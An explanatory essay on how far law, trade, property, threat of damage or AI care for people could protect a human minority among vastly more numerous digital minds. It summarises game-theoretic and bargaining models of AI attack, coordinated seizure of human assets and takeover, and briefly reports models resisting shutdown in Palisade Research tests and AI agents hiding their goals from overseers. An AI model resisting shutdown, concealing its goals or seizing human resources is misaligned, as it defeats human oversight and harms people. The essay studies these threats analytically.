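# Bargaining power between biological humans and a much larger digital population

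## How people could become a small minority, and what bargaining power means

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware. It may be an AI system or an emulation, which is a program that reproduces the workings of a particular brain. The term applies whether or not the mind is conscious. The digital population is all the digital minds running at a given time, including copies and variants. If making another digital mind becomes about as cheap as copying other software, biological humans could become a small minority of the agents that work, own things and make political claims.

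Economists, philosophers and legal scholars disagree about what, if anything, would protect people in that position. Much of the disagreement is about bargaining power, which is whatever lets a party get a larger share of what an agreement yields. A larger population may well have more bargaining power, but size alone does not provide it.

### Why a digital population could grow quickly

Producing a new human worker takes a pregnancy and about two decades of upbringing. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out that anyone with the hardware can quickly make an exact copy of a trained digital mind, with all its skills. The limit is then the supply of hardware, and firms have reason to build more as long as the work done on it covers the cost of manufacturing. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the number of digital minds could grow exponentially or faster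 until something else, such as a shortage of natural resources, stops it. Changes that would take a human population several centuries could happen within a fraction of one lifetime.

The price of hardware has been falling for decades. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026), a study for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, cites estimates that the performance of AI chips per dollar has improved by about 30 per cent a year. At that rate, a fixed sum buys twice as much computation in under three years. Digital minds could also be cheap to maintain, since they need no housing, transport or medicine. Shulman and Bostrom offer a hypothetical case in which the energy that sustains one human life for a month sustains ten digital minds for a year, a ratio of 120 to one. They add that if firms keep adding minds until the pay of the last one only just covers its running costs,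 wages fall towards that level, which may be too low for a human to live on.

Digital minds could also run faster than brains. Computer clocks tick millions of times faster than neurons fire, and Shulman and Bostrom think it likely that humanlike digital minds could think at least thousands of times faster than people, given enough hardware. They cite an estimate by the economist Robin Hanson that doubling a mind's speed requires close to double the hardware, up to speeds well above the human one. An owner with a fixed stock of machines could therefore run many slow minds or a few fast ones, with roughly the same total amount of thinking. But a mind running a thousand times faster than a person would have a thousand years of thinking time during one year of talks with people.

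Digital minds can also be replaced immediately. When an operator deletes one, a fully trained copy of the newest version can take over the same hardware, whereas human replacement starts with a newborn. Shulman and Bostrom therefore expect commercial pressure to delete older minds frequently. A digital population could stay the same size while nearly all its members, and possibly their goals, changed within a year.

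### How many there might be

None of this shows that anyone will want so many minds, or how soon. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025: 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise. To count as a digital mind in the survey, a system had to be capable of subjective experience and have at least roughly a typical human's capacity for welfare, meaning the capacity to be benefited or harmed in a way that matters morally.

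Caviola and Saad asked how many years it would take, after the first digital mind appears, for the combined welfare capacity of all digital minds to match that of a given number of humans. The median answers were one year for a thousand humans, two for a million, five for a billion and ten for a trillion.

For the five-year figure, respondents had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system and would exist by 2040, although their own median probability for any digital mind by that year was 40 per cent. Assuming such an early arrival favours fast growth, because digital minds that arrive that early are probably easy to make. Estimates also varied widely. Even without the respondents who answered "never", the mean time to reach the welfare capacity of a billion humans was about 89 years, because a few people expected it to take centuries. Caviola and Saad warn that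 their sample probably has too many people who already find digital minds plausible or important. The figure also measures welfare capacity, not population, so fewer than a billion super-beneficiaries, beings that turn resources into wellbeing far more efficiently than humans do, could reach the same total.

Some respondents gave reasons that others can check. One is that a company that has just trained a digital mind will own enough hardware to run many copies, much as a new version of ChatGPT becomes available to hundreds of millions of users on release. One respondent put the computing power of a human brain at about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so a billion brain-sized minds would need 10²⁴ and a trillion would need 10²⁷. Shiller projects that all the world's AI chips together will reach about 3 × 10²⁵ operations per second by 2050 in a moderate scenario, and about 3 × 10²⁷ in the most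 optimistic one. A billion such minds would use about a thirtieth of the moderate total. A trillion would need about thirty times that total, unless better software reduced the number of operations each mind requires.

In estimates from January 2026, Shiller counts a system as a digital mind, whether or not it is conscious, if it shows several of five observable traits: persistent goals, a stable personality, the ability to act in an environment, the ability to learn, and general intelligence. Shiller projects adoption for each possible use (virtual friends, assistants, tutors, robots, researchers, characters in simulated worlds) and adds up the results.

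| Year | Median | Mean | Upper estimate (97.5th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4.82 million | 265 million | 2.26 billion |
| 2035 | 253 million | 2.51 billion | 20.1 billion |
| 2040 | 561 million | 5.19 billion | 42.5 billion |
| 2045 | 874 million | 8.03 billion | 62.6 billion |
| 2050 | 1.34 billion | 12.1 billion | 91.3 billion |

The columns are rough because they are sums over the separate uses. Adding the medians probably gives a figure below the median of the total, because each use has a small chance of enormous numbers. The upper column is the total if every use hits its ceiling at once.

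Shiller's median projection for digital minds in 2050 is below today's human population of more than eight billion, so people would not be a minority. On the mean projection they probably would be, because unlikely scenarios with vast numbers of AI workers or inhabitants of simulations raise the mean. The kind of mind matters as much as the number. At the median, most digital minds are companions, assistants and game characters, and their number is tied to the number of human customers. It is hard to see a virtual friend that runs six hours a week as a party to a settlement between populations. Shiller expects relatively few "free agents", systems that pursue their own goals without an assigned role, but adds that without regulation some of them might reproduce. The projections leave out that possibility, as well as a world transformed by artificial general intelligence. The case in which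 people become a *tiny* minority therefore lies mostly outside Shiller's central estimate, and it requires digital minds whose numbers no longer depend on what human customers want.

### What counts as one mind

Shiller also estimates the number of digital minds from the supply of chips, and the total depends heavily on how much computing power each mind is assumed to need. The calculation gives digital minds 0.1 per cent of the computing power in a fairly optimistic projection for 2050. If each mind needs only as much as a small language model of 2023, that share could run about 284 billion minds. If each needs 10¹⁵ operations per second, the figure used for a human brain, it could run about 400 million.

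The number of digital minds would be uncertain even if all the hardware were known. For example, a company might train one model and install 1,000 copies on its servers. If each copy held 200 conversations at once, 200,000 instances would be running, and these might work in 50 coordinated groups. The company could then be hosting one mind, 50, 1,000 or 200,000, depending on whether we count models, groups, copies or instances.

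*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) treats this as a practical problem for law. In its opening story, a householder lets an AI agent improve a slow internet connection. The agent launches seventeen copies of itself, consults a service built on another company's model, sends out a cluster of small, cheap agents and coordinates with the device that runs the house. One of them uses a defence contractor's network without permission. By the time investigators call, the small agents no longer exist, and it is unclear whether the original agent and its copies were one actor or eighteen. The story is set in 2030, but the makers of Kimi K2.5, a current model, already advertise swarms of up to 100 sub-agents.

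Arbel and colleagues propose counting agents by their goals, so that any collection of systems acting on one reasonably coherent set of goals is a single agent, however many chips or copies it involves. In their example of identical twins, if one twin does not care what happens to her sister, punishing the sister will not deter her, and a court must treat them as separate agents. If both are content as long as either succeeds, they will shift blame and money between them, and a court must treat them as one. Copies of a model could fit either case. In shutdown tests by Palisade Research, which Arbel and colleagues discuss, models that already resisted being switched off resisted more when the prompt described the running copy as the only one. This suggests that some models treat other copies as a continuation of themselves, though it is weak evidence about how large populations would behave.

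Counting by goals is the right approach for bargaining, because a million instances that share one goal and act together are a single party with a great deal of labour. If their goals conflict, they are rivals, and people might strike separate deals with some of them. Counting this way is hard, since nobody can yet read a system's goals reliably from its internal workings, and two instances may behave alike while pursuing different goals.

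### The Nash bargaining solution

The standard account of how two parties divide the benefits of an agreement comes from the mathematician John Nash, who published it in 1950. It starts from the possible divisions and the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they reach no agreement. Nash's solution is the division that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point. If people receive *x* and the digital side receives *y*, and without an agreement they would get *d* and *e* respectively, the solution maximises (*x* − *d*)(*y* − *e*).

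Suppose people and a digital population can produce 100 units together, and each side cares only about how many units it gets. Without an agreement, people would have 10 units and the digital side 60, so cooperation adds 30. If people get 25 and the digital side gets 75, each side gains 15, and the product of their gains is 225. No other split gives a higher product. A split of 20 and 80, for example, gives gains of 10 and 20, with a product of 200. The split of 25 and 75 gives each side its fallback plus half of the added 30.

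If the digital side learns to manage better without people, and people fare worse without a deal, the fallbacks might become 5 units for people and 90 for the digital side. Cooperation then adds only 5 units. Splitting that gain equally gives people 7.5 units and the digital side 92.5.

Whether people should welcome either outcome depends on how well off they were before there was a digital population. In this example, that pre-AI baseline is 20. A deal at 25 leaves people better off than before, while a deal at 7.5 leaves them with well under half of what they had. They would still sign the second deal, because refusing would leave them with 5. That deal is voluntary and wastes nothing. Better negotiators could not have got people back to 20, because the digital side has no reason to accept less than 90, which leaves at most 10 for people.

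*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) builds a formal model around this gap. Mohseni argues that bargaining protects a party's fallback, or disagreement point, and that nothing in the theory ties this point to what the party had before the two sides met. The fallback can drop below that baseline without a war if an AI can outbid people for land, energy and materials once cooperation ends. Mohseni grants that it might not drop. If a digital population could get everything it wanted without touching anything people have, people's fallback in the example would stay at 20, and no voluntary deal could leave them with less. How far the fallback would fall depends on resources and on what digital minds want, so it can't be calculated from the bargaining formula alone.

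Mohseni argues that bargaining theory can apply to two populations even if neither has a single spokesman and they never formally negotiate. The two sides must be able to have different preferences, each must be able to affect how the other fares, and what each side gets must depend on what would happen if cooperation stopped. Where AI systems remain tools with no goals of their own, the same analysis applies, but the second party is the people who control them.

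Population size affects the split only indirectly. If the digital population doubled while the total and the fallbacks stayed the same, the split would still be 25 and 75, and each digital mind would get half as much. But more digital workers may be able to run more of the economy alone, which is one way the digital side's fallback could rise from 60 to 90.

They may also matter through the weight each side carries in dividing the gains. A later version of Nash's solution lets this weight vary instead of dividing the gains equally, and Mohseni uses it to represent advantages such as patience, speed of action and the ability to commit to a position. If people carried only a quarter of the weight, even with the favourable fallbacks of 10 and 60 they would get 10 plus a quarter of 30, or 17.5, which is below their baseline of 20.

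Large numbers can weaken a side that cannot act together. Mohseni shows that if an AI can buy the same input from any of several identical human groups, the groups undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had without a deal, however badly the AI needs the input. But when several AIs compete to work with people, the human share rises, up to the value of what people contribute.

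### Where people's strength could come from

Five possible sources of human strength recur in the debate, and they affect the bargain in different ways. Work gives people leverage, meaning something they can withhold, as long as the digital side produces less without them. The ability to do damage, for instance by cutting off power or shutting down data centres, also reduces what the digital side would get without a deal. Mohseni measures such damage against everything the AI could produce, so a fixed capacity to do damage counts for less as output grows.

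Property lets people charge for land, machines or company shares that others want to use. Votes and public office let them set taxes and decide what digital minds may own. Both depend on rules that someone has to enforce, and both could lose their force even if no one formally repeals those rules. Care is the weight that digital minds give to human wellbeing for its own sake. Unlike the other sources of bargaining power, it changes what digital minds want from an agreement, so it can help people who would fare very badly without one.

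There are four positions on which of these would last. One, which Hanson has defended, is that trade and a body of law accepted by both populations would let people live on income from what they own. Another, which Mohseni shares, is that once digital minds no longer need people or have much to fear from them, only their care for people can keep human lives as good as before. A third is that a digital economy could grow so large that a tiny share of it would keep every person rich, and the other side would hardly notice the loss. The fourth is that people should keep political control, including control over who may vote when a voter can be copied.

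## The case that shared law and trade would protect people

Retired people produce little that others want to buy, and most could not defend their savings by force. They can still live well because the law protects what they own and the rest of society has reasons to uphold that law. Hanson (2009), in *Prefer Law to Values*, argues that biological humans could live on similar terms among far more capable digital minds.

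### A law that digital minds need for themselves

Hanson, who later wrote *The Age of Em*, a book about a society of emulations, compares living with future robots, his word for AIs and computers in general, to moving to a foreign country. Someone who has to move looks for people they like, cheap goods, and a low risk of theft and violence. They don't look for short and sickly neighbours, or choose by what the locals tell survey researchers about their values. Hanson thinks two groups he had just heard from missed this point. Most of his law and economics students wanted robots to be weak, stupid and easy to kill, while two dozen experts at a workshop mostly agreed that robots must have the right values.

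As long as digital minds are not vastly more capable than people, Hanson would want them to be as able and law-abiding as possible, because able partners are worth more. Once they are vastly more capable, people will have few skills to sell and will depend on digital minds respecting people's property. In a vast and rich economy, the income from that property should buy people a "comfortable if not central place". Hanson grants that new digital minds with votes could overturn the law, and that very unhappy ones could revolt. Otherwise, he thinks people needn't care much what digital minds want, provided that these minds get it mainly through trade.

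Shared law would protect people only if digital minds needed it for their own purposes. They would own things, lend to one another and have disputes over contracts. If the same body of law settles those disputes and protects human property, a digital mind that helps to seize human assets weakens the rules that protect its own. The law would then protect what people keep if bargaining fails, which bargaining theory calls their disagreement point. For example, a digital mind that could not agree on a price with a human landowner would have to do without the land.

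*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, explains why the strong would accept shared law. Without law, the strongest coalition takes what it wants, and the fighting harms everyone. Under law, the members of a very large group commit in advance to side with whoever is attacked, so a robber faces the combined strength of all the others. Anyone who wants to break the commitment has to win over members who hold most of the group's power before someone reports the plot, and each member they approach risks punishment for keeping quiet. People could therefore be nearly powerless and still be safe, as long as enough powerful agents kept the commitment.

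### Rights for AIs, and peaceful obsolescence

*Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024) is about how the two populations would reach the retirement Hanson describes. Barnett expects AI agents that can plan far ahead and act on their own to appear in large numbers within about a decade, some of them with goals that people don't share. He also expects them to appear before AIs overwhelmingly surpass human abilities, so at first they could not take over by force. Their owners could modify them or shut them down at any moment. An agent in that position has good reason to hide its goals, and people have good reason to watch it ever more closely.

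Barnett suggests letting such agents own property, make contracts and work for themselves. He considers an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. If it had roughly human ability and stole, it would risk being imprisoned or deactivated, and it makes no paperclips while switched off. If it can legally earn money and buy a factory, honest work gets it more paperclips than crime. Barnett grants that this fails for an AI that values theft for its own sake, but thinks such goals are rare. He would also keep some technical controls. If AIs turn out to share human goals, he thinks little would be lost by granting the rights, since the AIs could give their earnings to people.

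This proposal comes with a forecast of peaceful obsolescence. Human work loses its economic value, but people have time to prepare, and they live on property and public benefits or join the digital population through emulation. Digital minds and people who have enhanced their own thinking come to hold most of the wealth and political influence, and the legal system changes substantially to accommodate them. The remaining humans would rely on this new majority to keep the parts of the law that mattered to them, including those that supported their retirement, because they would not control the law themselves.

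### From a single fight to repeated trade

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the legal scholar Salib and the philosopher Goldstein (2026) use game theory to make the case for AI rights more precise. They begin with current law, under which an AI is its owner's property. Suppose a company owns a system whose goals overlap with its own by 40 per cent, and could replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80 per cent. The company will want to replace it. The system could not pursue its goals once replaced, so it has reason to resist. The company benefits from shutting the system down, while anyone who might help the company shares the risk of retaliation.

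Salib and Goldstein model people and AIs as the two players in a game. Each can attack or ignore the other. A human attack means shutting AIs down, retraining them or taking total control of them, and an AI attack means anything that stops people from pursuing their own goals. A side that attacks would use full force, because a limited attack would leave the other able to strike back. Each cell of the table gives the AIs' payoff first and the human payoff second. The numbers are illustrative, and only their order affects the result.

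| | People attack | People ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AIs ignore | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If people attack, AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If people hold back, AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for AIs either way, so it is their dominant strategy, and the same reasoning applies to people. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although both could have had 3,000 by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. These payoffs are based on the assumptions that the winner gets the loser's resources, fighting destroys some of what there is to win, striking first is better than defending, and a war between two attackers destroys the most.

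Threatening AIs with punishment would not help, since they already expect the worst. Promising not to delete them would help little more. Salib and Goldstein model a law that forbids the harshest treatment but still lets owners make AIs work for human goals. Under this law, an AI gets 1,500 by obeying and 1,000 by fighting, while people get 3,500, compared with 3,000 if they left AIs alone. But the arrangement fails if the payoffs change slightly. If an unopposed attack brought people 3,999 instead of 5,000, they would have to give up more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile for AIs, and would do better to leave them alone. AIs would also doubt the promise, because people would have to give something up every day to keep it.

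Both sides can gain from a contract that a court enforces. Suppose an AI wants computing time and a group of people want a vaccine. If they trade and both keep their word, each gets a payoff of 3. Without a court, either side could take what it was promised and give nothing back, which would leave the cheat with 5 and the other with 0. Neither will risk the trade, so each gets 1. If a court makes the cheat pay damages and legal costs, cheating yields only 2, so both keep their word. The AI needs the right to own what it earns, or its owner could take the computing time. It also needs the right to sue for harm, or people could force it to accept a deal by threatening to destroy it.

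No contract could rule out an attack, because if one side broke a promise not to destroy the other, there might be no court left to hear the case. Salib and Goldstein rely instead on a long series of small deals. The two sides can keep trading until one attacks, which ends the game. If each side gains 3 from every deal, it has more than 5,000 after 1,667 deals, which is more than any attack could have brought it.

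The article's simple arithmetic is not enough to support this conclusion. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the lower value a player puts on later gains, and suggest that including it would generally just raise the number of deals required. That holds only if the discount from one deal to the next is tiny. If each deal is worth a fraction δ of the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only when δ is above 0.9994. For illustration, at a discount of 5 per cent a year, one deal a week for ever is worth about 3,100, so attacking is the better choice, while a thousand deals a year are worth about 60,000. The peace therefore depends on how much the two sides have to trade, and it would weaken if people had less to sell.

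The prize for a successful attack also stays at 5,000 in the game, however rich both sides become. In reality, an attacker could seize whatever people had earned by trading. Mutual attack remains possible even after AIs receive their rights, because a side that expects an attack still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. Trade is the better choice only for a side that expects the other to trade too. This improves on a game in which attack is always best, but people's safety still depends on whether the other side expects them to trade.

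Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence from human conflicts. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In a randomised trial, researchers gave some Israelis a chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares, which made them more likely to vote for peace. One review of research on trade and war found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as finding the opposite. This evidence supports the general idea that trade discourages violence, but all of it comes from groups of humans with roughly equal abilities, not from cases where one group could do everything the other did at a fraction of the price.

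Salib and Goldstein restrict their argument to AIs of "moderate power", which have roughly human-level abilities, with a wide margin on either side. Weaker systems are those that people can reliably control. They exclude high-power systems, which could reliably overpower humanity if they chose to, because such systems might need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking. A superintelligent AI would not necessarily be high-power, since human work might still be worth buying. If human work were not worth buying, Salib and Goldstein accept that legal rights for AIs would no longer make people safe. A digital majority that could run the whole economy alone is therefore close to the case they exclude.

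### When a dominant power gains by restraint

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Thompson (2026) assumes an AI that is stronger than humanity, wants resources and gives human welfare no weight, and asks when it would still leave people something.

The paper starts with an AI that people can still punish. The AI can buy zinc from the people who own it or steal it from them. Its payoff is *E* if it buys, *S* if it steals and goes unpunished, and −*P* if it steals and is punished, where *S* > *E* > −*P*. After a theft, people can accept a loss of *H* or spend *C* on recovering the zinc and punishing the AI. A threat to punish is believable only if *C* is smaller than *H*, since otherwise people would do better to accept the loss. When the threat is believable, the AI buys the zinc.

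Thompson then removes the punishment but lets people move between rival AIs. Each AI takes less, because taking too much would drive away the people whose output it depends on. Next, Thompson removes the rivals, leaving people trapped under a single ruler. The paper borrows the economist Mancur Olson's argument that a ruler with a lasting hold on a population has a stake in its output and so does not ruin it. Suppose, for illustration, that people produce 100 units a year, would go on producing if the AI took 40, and would produce nothing more if it took everything. Taking everything would yield 100 units once, but taking 40 every year is worth more to an AI that values a unit of output next year at over 60 per cent of a unit this year.

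In Thompson's bleakest setting, the AI has no lasting stake in people, but people can still refuse to produce more than they need to survive. The AI cannot steal goods that do not exist yet, so if it wants them it has to pay in advance. The economist Peter Leeson found this pattern in dealings with bandits in west central Africa before colonial rule. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome can happen only if people can neither punish the AI nor leave, and the AI cares only about the short run.

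These results offer people only limited protection. Thompson's people escape destruction, but they grow worse off with each step, and in the invented example they lose 40 per cent of their output for good. That could easily put them below their pre-AI baseline. The restraint also protects only what people have yet to produce. Land, mines and company shares already exist, so an AI could gain by taking them even if people then stopped working. Hanson's retired humanity would own assets of that kind and produce little, so it would be poorly placed to threaten a strike and would have to rely on the law for its safety.

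### Could digital minds keep the law and exclude people from it?

A digital majority might agree to keep respecting one another's property while taking what humans own. Hanson (2009) answers this objection in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*. He concedes that everyone else could always rob or enslave some small group, but notes that today's majority doesn't do this to retirees or to people over a hundred, though it could.

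Hanson argues that a seizure is hard to organise, so the victims must own enough to make it worthwhile. Success also makes the next seizure easier to organise, so everyone who took part has to wonder who will be next. A group with many ties to the rest of society is even harder to rob, because its members hear of the plan early, retaliate, and suggest other victims, and its removal would damage everyone who did business with it. Hanson made a similar point in a 1994 essay on emulations. Short people could in principle kill all the tall people tonight, but then blond people might be next, and some of the short people's best friends are tall. Revolts and wars are more common between groups that live apart, so Hanson wants digital minds to live, work and borrow alongside people, and warns against treating them as property or taxing them especially heavily.

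Another example with invented numbers shows when the fear of being next would deter a seizure. Suppose people own 1 per cent of everything, and digital minds seize it and divide it in proportion to what each already has. Each mind becomes about 1 per cent richer. If the seizure also creates a 2 per cent chance that a later coalition will take everything a mind owns, that mind loses on average by joining in, but if the added chance is 0.1 per cent, it gains. A small human share of wealth makes seizure less tempting, but people are safe only if digital minds think that robbing them would put others at risk.

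*Might law save us from uncaring AI* argues that a clear line between people and machines would weaken this protection. A conspiracy is hard to organise when nobody knows who will take which side. With a clear line, each digital mind can guess that the others will side with the machines, without anyone having to send an incriminating message. Taking from people would also look like a special case that sets no precedent for taking from anyone else. In the example above, this could reduce the added risk from 2 per cent to 0.1 per cent. The post's remedy is to blur the line with many kinds of machine and of human–machine mixture, and above all never to give the two populations separate laws.

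Legal systems have drawn such lines before. Fortune (2015) describes how, in the United States before the Civil War, various states and other jurisdictions kept a separate and very unequal body of law for slaves. These slave codes mostly treated slaves as property and gave them few protections, particularly against their owners. Meanwhile, free people made contracts and sued one another under the ordinary law. A legal system can evidently serve the people inside it for generations while denying nearly everything to a class outside it. The comparison is imperfect because the codes excluded slaves from the beginning, whereas Hanson is thinking of people who already own property and deal with everyone else.

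The Portuguese Inquisition fits his case more closely. In a passage that Salib and Goldstein quote, the historian Pieter Emmer describes how it pursued merchants from families of converted Jews, partly because it knew they were rich. It confiscated everything its victims owned and used the money to find more victims. The damage spread much as Hanson would expect. Foreign traders could not recover loans from debtors the Inquisition had imprisoned, and became reluctant to deal with Portuguese merchants at all. The seizures hurt Portugal as a whole, but they continued because the Inquisition had a good deal of autonomy and funded itself partly from them, so it did not need the consent of everyone they harmed.

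It is also unclear how much of today's safety comes from law. Most people would not rob the elderly even if they were guaranteed that nothing else would change, so sympathy may protect retirees as much as fear of setting a precedent does. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* considers groups that many people would happily rob, such as hated minorities. Its author thinks that even they usually fare better than they would without law, but admits to not having studied the matter. A commenter on Barnett's proposal raised a similar objection, arguing that people seldom even look for clever ways to cheat because nearly all of them badly want to fit in, and that AIs may have no such wish. Barnett answered that people hold back because cheating usually fails, and that if it worked reliably, others would copy it until it became normal.

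The same commenter used bargaining theory to challenge Barnett, who had cited the political scientist James Fearon's argument that rational enemies can usually find a deal that both prefer to war. If AIs don't care about people, the commenter replied, they could all gain by agreeing to take everything people have. The deal that avoids war would then be extortion, and its terms would get worse for people as war became less risky for the AIs. In the extreme case, AIs might offer people a painless death in return for not resisting, and both sides would still prefer it to a fight. Barnett's incentives can hold back an AI that acts alone and fears punishment by the rest, but they do much less if those who would punish it are taking part too.

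### One party or many

Hanson's argument requires many digital minds that own separate property and are each a little afraid of the others. Salib and Goldstein instead model all AIs as a single player. They think this may be accurate, because coordinated copies with identical goals count as one party and the first highly capable AI may draw investment away from any rival. A single party needs no courts to settle internal disputes and has no reason to fear being the next target after humans. Hanson's argument then no longer applies, and only the gains from trade are left to protect people.

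People are in a stronger position if the digital population consists of many parties with conflicting goals. Rival AIs then bid for human business, as Mohseni describes, and people can leave a greedy ruler, as Thompson describes. A world of a few large blocs, each made up of millions of copies, is an intermediate case. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* points out that if three agents held as much power as everyone else combined, they could organise a takeover far more easily than millions could. Hanson's argument therefore depends on how many independent owners there are, however many copies each of them runs.

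If hundreds of copies of one system worked together smoothly on a task their operator had set, that would weaken the argument that people are protected because conspiracies are hard to organise. But agents working on the same task have little to quarrel about, and they would have much more to quarrel about if they were dividing up land and machines.

Digital populations may also change too quickly to form ties with people. Hanson's reply assumes that digital minds gain power gradually and peacefully, and build such ties as they do so. If operators replace most of the population every year, as Shulman and Bostrom think possible, the newest minds may have no human friends or business partners unless they inherit those of the minds they replaced.

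Separate legal rights might help keep the digital population divided. Copies that own different things and answer for their own debts can lose something to one another, so they have a use for courts. But ownership alone doesn't make them rivals. Copies that share a goal, like the cooperative twins in Arbel and colleagues' example, could hold a million separate bank accounts and still act together in deciding whether to let people keep theirs.

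## The case that only AI's concern for people would protect them

A law protects a weak party only as long as someone enforces it. If people had nothing left to withhold from digital minds and no way to harm them, the enforcers would be digital minds too. Mohseni therefore argues that even with binding laws, people would depend on whether the enforcing AI cared about them, or on a restriction built into the AIs themselves, which Mohseni counts as a form of care.

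Others hold this view without a formal model. Mohseni cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who thinks an AI will replace people unless it cares for them as a mother cares for her baby. Mohseni adds formulas for the point at which trade stops protecting people and how much care would be needed instead.

### The model

People and the AI divide one unit of resources, which can stand for all land, energy and materials. "The AI" means the whole digital population, acting as a single party. If people receive a share *x*, the AI keeps 1 − *x*.

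The human payoff is 1 − *e*^(−*sx*), where *e* is about 2.718, *s* is the productivity of resources in human hands and *x* is the share of resources people have. The payoff is zero when people have nothing, and each extra unit of resources adds less than the one before. Before AI, people had all the resources and *s* was 1, which gives a baseline payoff of about 0.63. People reach that baseline whenever *sx* equals 1, so as AI raises *s*, the share they need falls to 1/*s*. If AI makes resources 100 times as productive in human hands, people need 1 per cent of them to live as well as before.

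The AI has its own goal, and its full output towards that goal is its capability, κ, multiplied by the resources it keeps. It reaches full output only if people receive enough to sustain their work, institutions and infrastructure. Otherwise its output falls to a fraction θ of the full amount, where θ is the AI's independence. If people stop contributing, an AI with θ = 0.6 loses 40 per cent of its output, and an AI with θ = 1 loses none.

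The AI's payoff is a weighted average of its goal output and the human payoff, where the weight on the human payoff, α, measures how much the AI cares about people. If α is 0, the AI gives people resources only in exchange for what they supply, and if α is 1, it values only the human payoff.

Mohseni then applies Nash's bargaining solution, with a variable weight for the AI's bargaining power. If the two sides fail to agree, each may lose something. Mohseni assumes that four quantities shift in the AI's favour as it becomes more capable.

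| Quantity | Meaning | Assumed trend |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Fraction of its full output that the AI could produce without people | Rises |
| Cost of conflict for people | Fraction of their pre-AI payoff that people lose without a deal | Rises |
| Cost of conflict for the AI | Output the AI loses without a deal, as a fraction of the most it could produce | Falls |
| The AI's bargaining power | Advantages such as patience, speed and the ability to commit | Rises |

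### Where trade stops protecting people

An AI that doesn't care about people will compare working with them to working alone. Alone, with all the resources, it produces κθ. If it gives people a share *x* that keeps them contributing, it produces κ(1 − *x*). It gains from working with people only if *x* is less than 1 − θ, and people are better off than before only if *x* is greater than 1/*s*. A deal that benefits both is therefore possible only while the AI's independence, θ, is below one minus the larger of the share people need to match their baseline and the share that keeps them contributing.

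Suppose people need 1 per cent of resources to match their baseline, but sustaining their contribution takes 5 per cent. For both sides to gain from a deal, independence must be below 95 per cent. At 94 per cent, the AI could give people 5.5 per cent and produce 94.5 per cent of its maximum, so both would gain. At 96 per cent, giving people the smallest share that keeps them working would leave the AI with 95 per cent, so it does better alone. People then get no deal, even though they would have accepted much less than 5 per cent.

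Capability does not affect this limit, because an AI ten times as capable gains ten times as much whether it works with people or without them. Mohseni therefore recommends tracking how much AI still depends on people for labour, chips and power, as well as how capable it is.

People may not get a good deal even when one is possible. Suppose that *s* is 3, so people need a third of all resources, and that they would lose half their pre-AI payoff without a deal. An AI with all the bargaining power offers them only enough to match what they would have without a deal, about 13 per cent of resources. People end up with half their baseline even though the AI cannot produce anything without them. On one path that Mohseni computes, also with *s* at 3, trade could in principle protect people until independence reached 67 per cent. But people fall below their baseline at only about 34 per cent, because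 the AI's bargaining power and people's losses from conflict rise along the way.

Mohseni also tested 16,384 combinations of values, drawn from wide ranges. A mutually beneficial deal with an uncaring AI was possible in 62 per cent of them, but bargaining produced such a deal in only 37 per cent. These figures depend on the ranges Mohseni chose and are not probabilities.

People's ability to do damage can make up for some of their lost usefulness. A fully independent AI prefers a deal that leaves people above their baseline to a conflict only if people could destroy a larger fraction of its output than the share they need. If they need 1 per cent and could destroy 5 units of output, they could deter an AI that produces 100 units, but not one that produces 10,000. If human productivity also rose a hundredfold, however, people would need only 0.01 per cent of resources, which is less than the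 0.05 per cent of output they could destroy. But an AI with all the bargaining power could still hold people to what they would get without a deal. It would also be better off if people didn't exist, which gives it a reason to remove their ability to threaten it.

Some very unequal partnerships in biology have lasted, and these seem to be counterexamples. Mitochondria, the structures that supply energy in most complex cells, descend from independent organisms and have lived inside their hosts ever since. Mohseni replies that such partnerships last either because the stronger partner still needs the weaker one or because it controls the weaker one's reproduction. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do an essential job. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half after tractors and motor vehicles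 replaced them. Farm animals that people still use survive in huge numbers, but people set the terms, and few people would want to be in the animals' position.

### How much care would be enough

An AI that is fully independent, doesn't care about people and can't be made worse off by them loses output by leaving them resources and gets nothing in return. Only care can then keep people at their baseline. Suppose the AI also has all the bargaining power. It will give people more resources only while the gain it sees in their payoff, weighted by its care for them, α, exceeds the loss to its own goal, weighted by 1 − α. At the share that restores the baseline, an extra unit of resources would raise the human payoff by *s*/*e* and set back the AI's goal by κ. Keeping people at their baseline therefore requires α to be at least κ / (κ + *s*/*e*).

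| Productivity in human hands (*s*) | Share people need | Capability (κ) | Care required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 100 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 1% | 10,000 | 0.996 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 10,000 | 0.73 |

When *s* is 100, an AI with a capability of 100 must weight the human payoff about 2.7 times as heavily as its own output. An AI with a capability of 10,000 must weight it about 272 times as heavily, because it could do much more for its own goal with the same 1 per cent of resources.

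Better bargaining terms would not help people much, because an AI that cares about them less than a certain minimum would rather keep everything than accept any division that restores their baseline. Mohseni's formula for this minimum holds under any bargaining rule. It gives about 0.61 at a capability of 100 and 0.994 at 10,000, again with *s* at 100.

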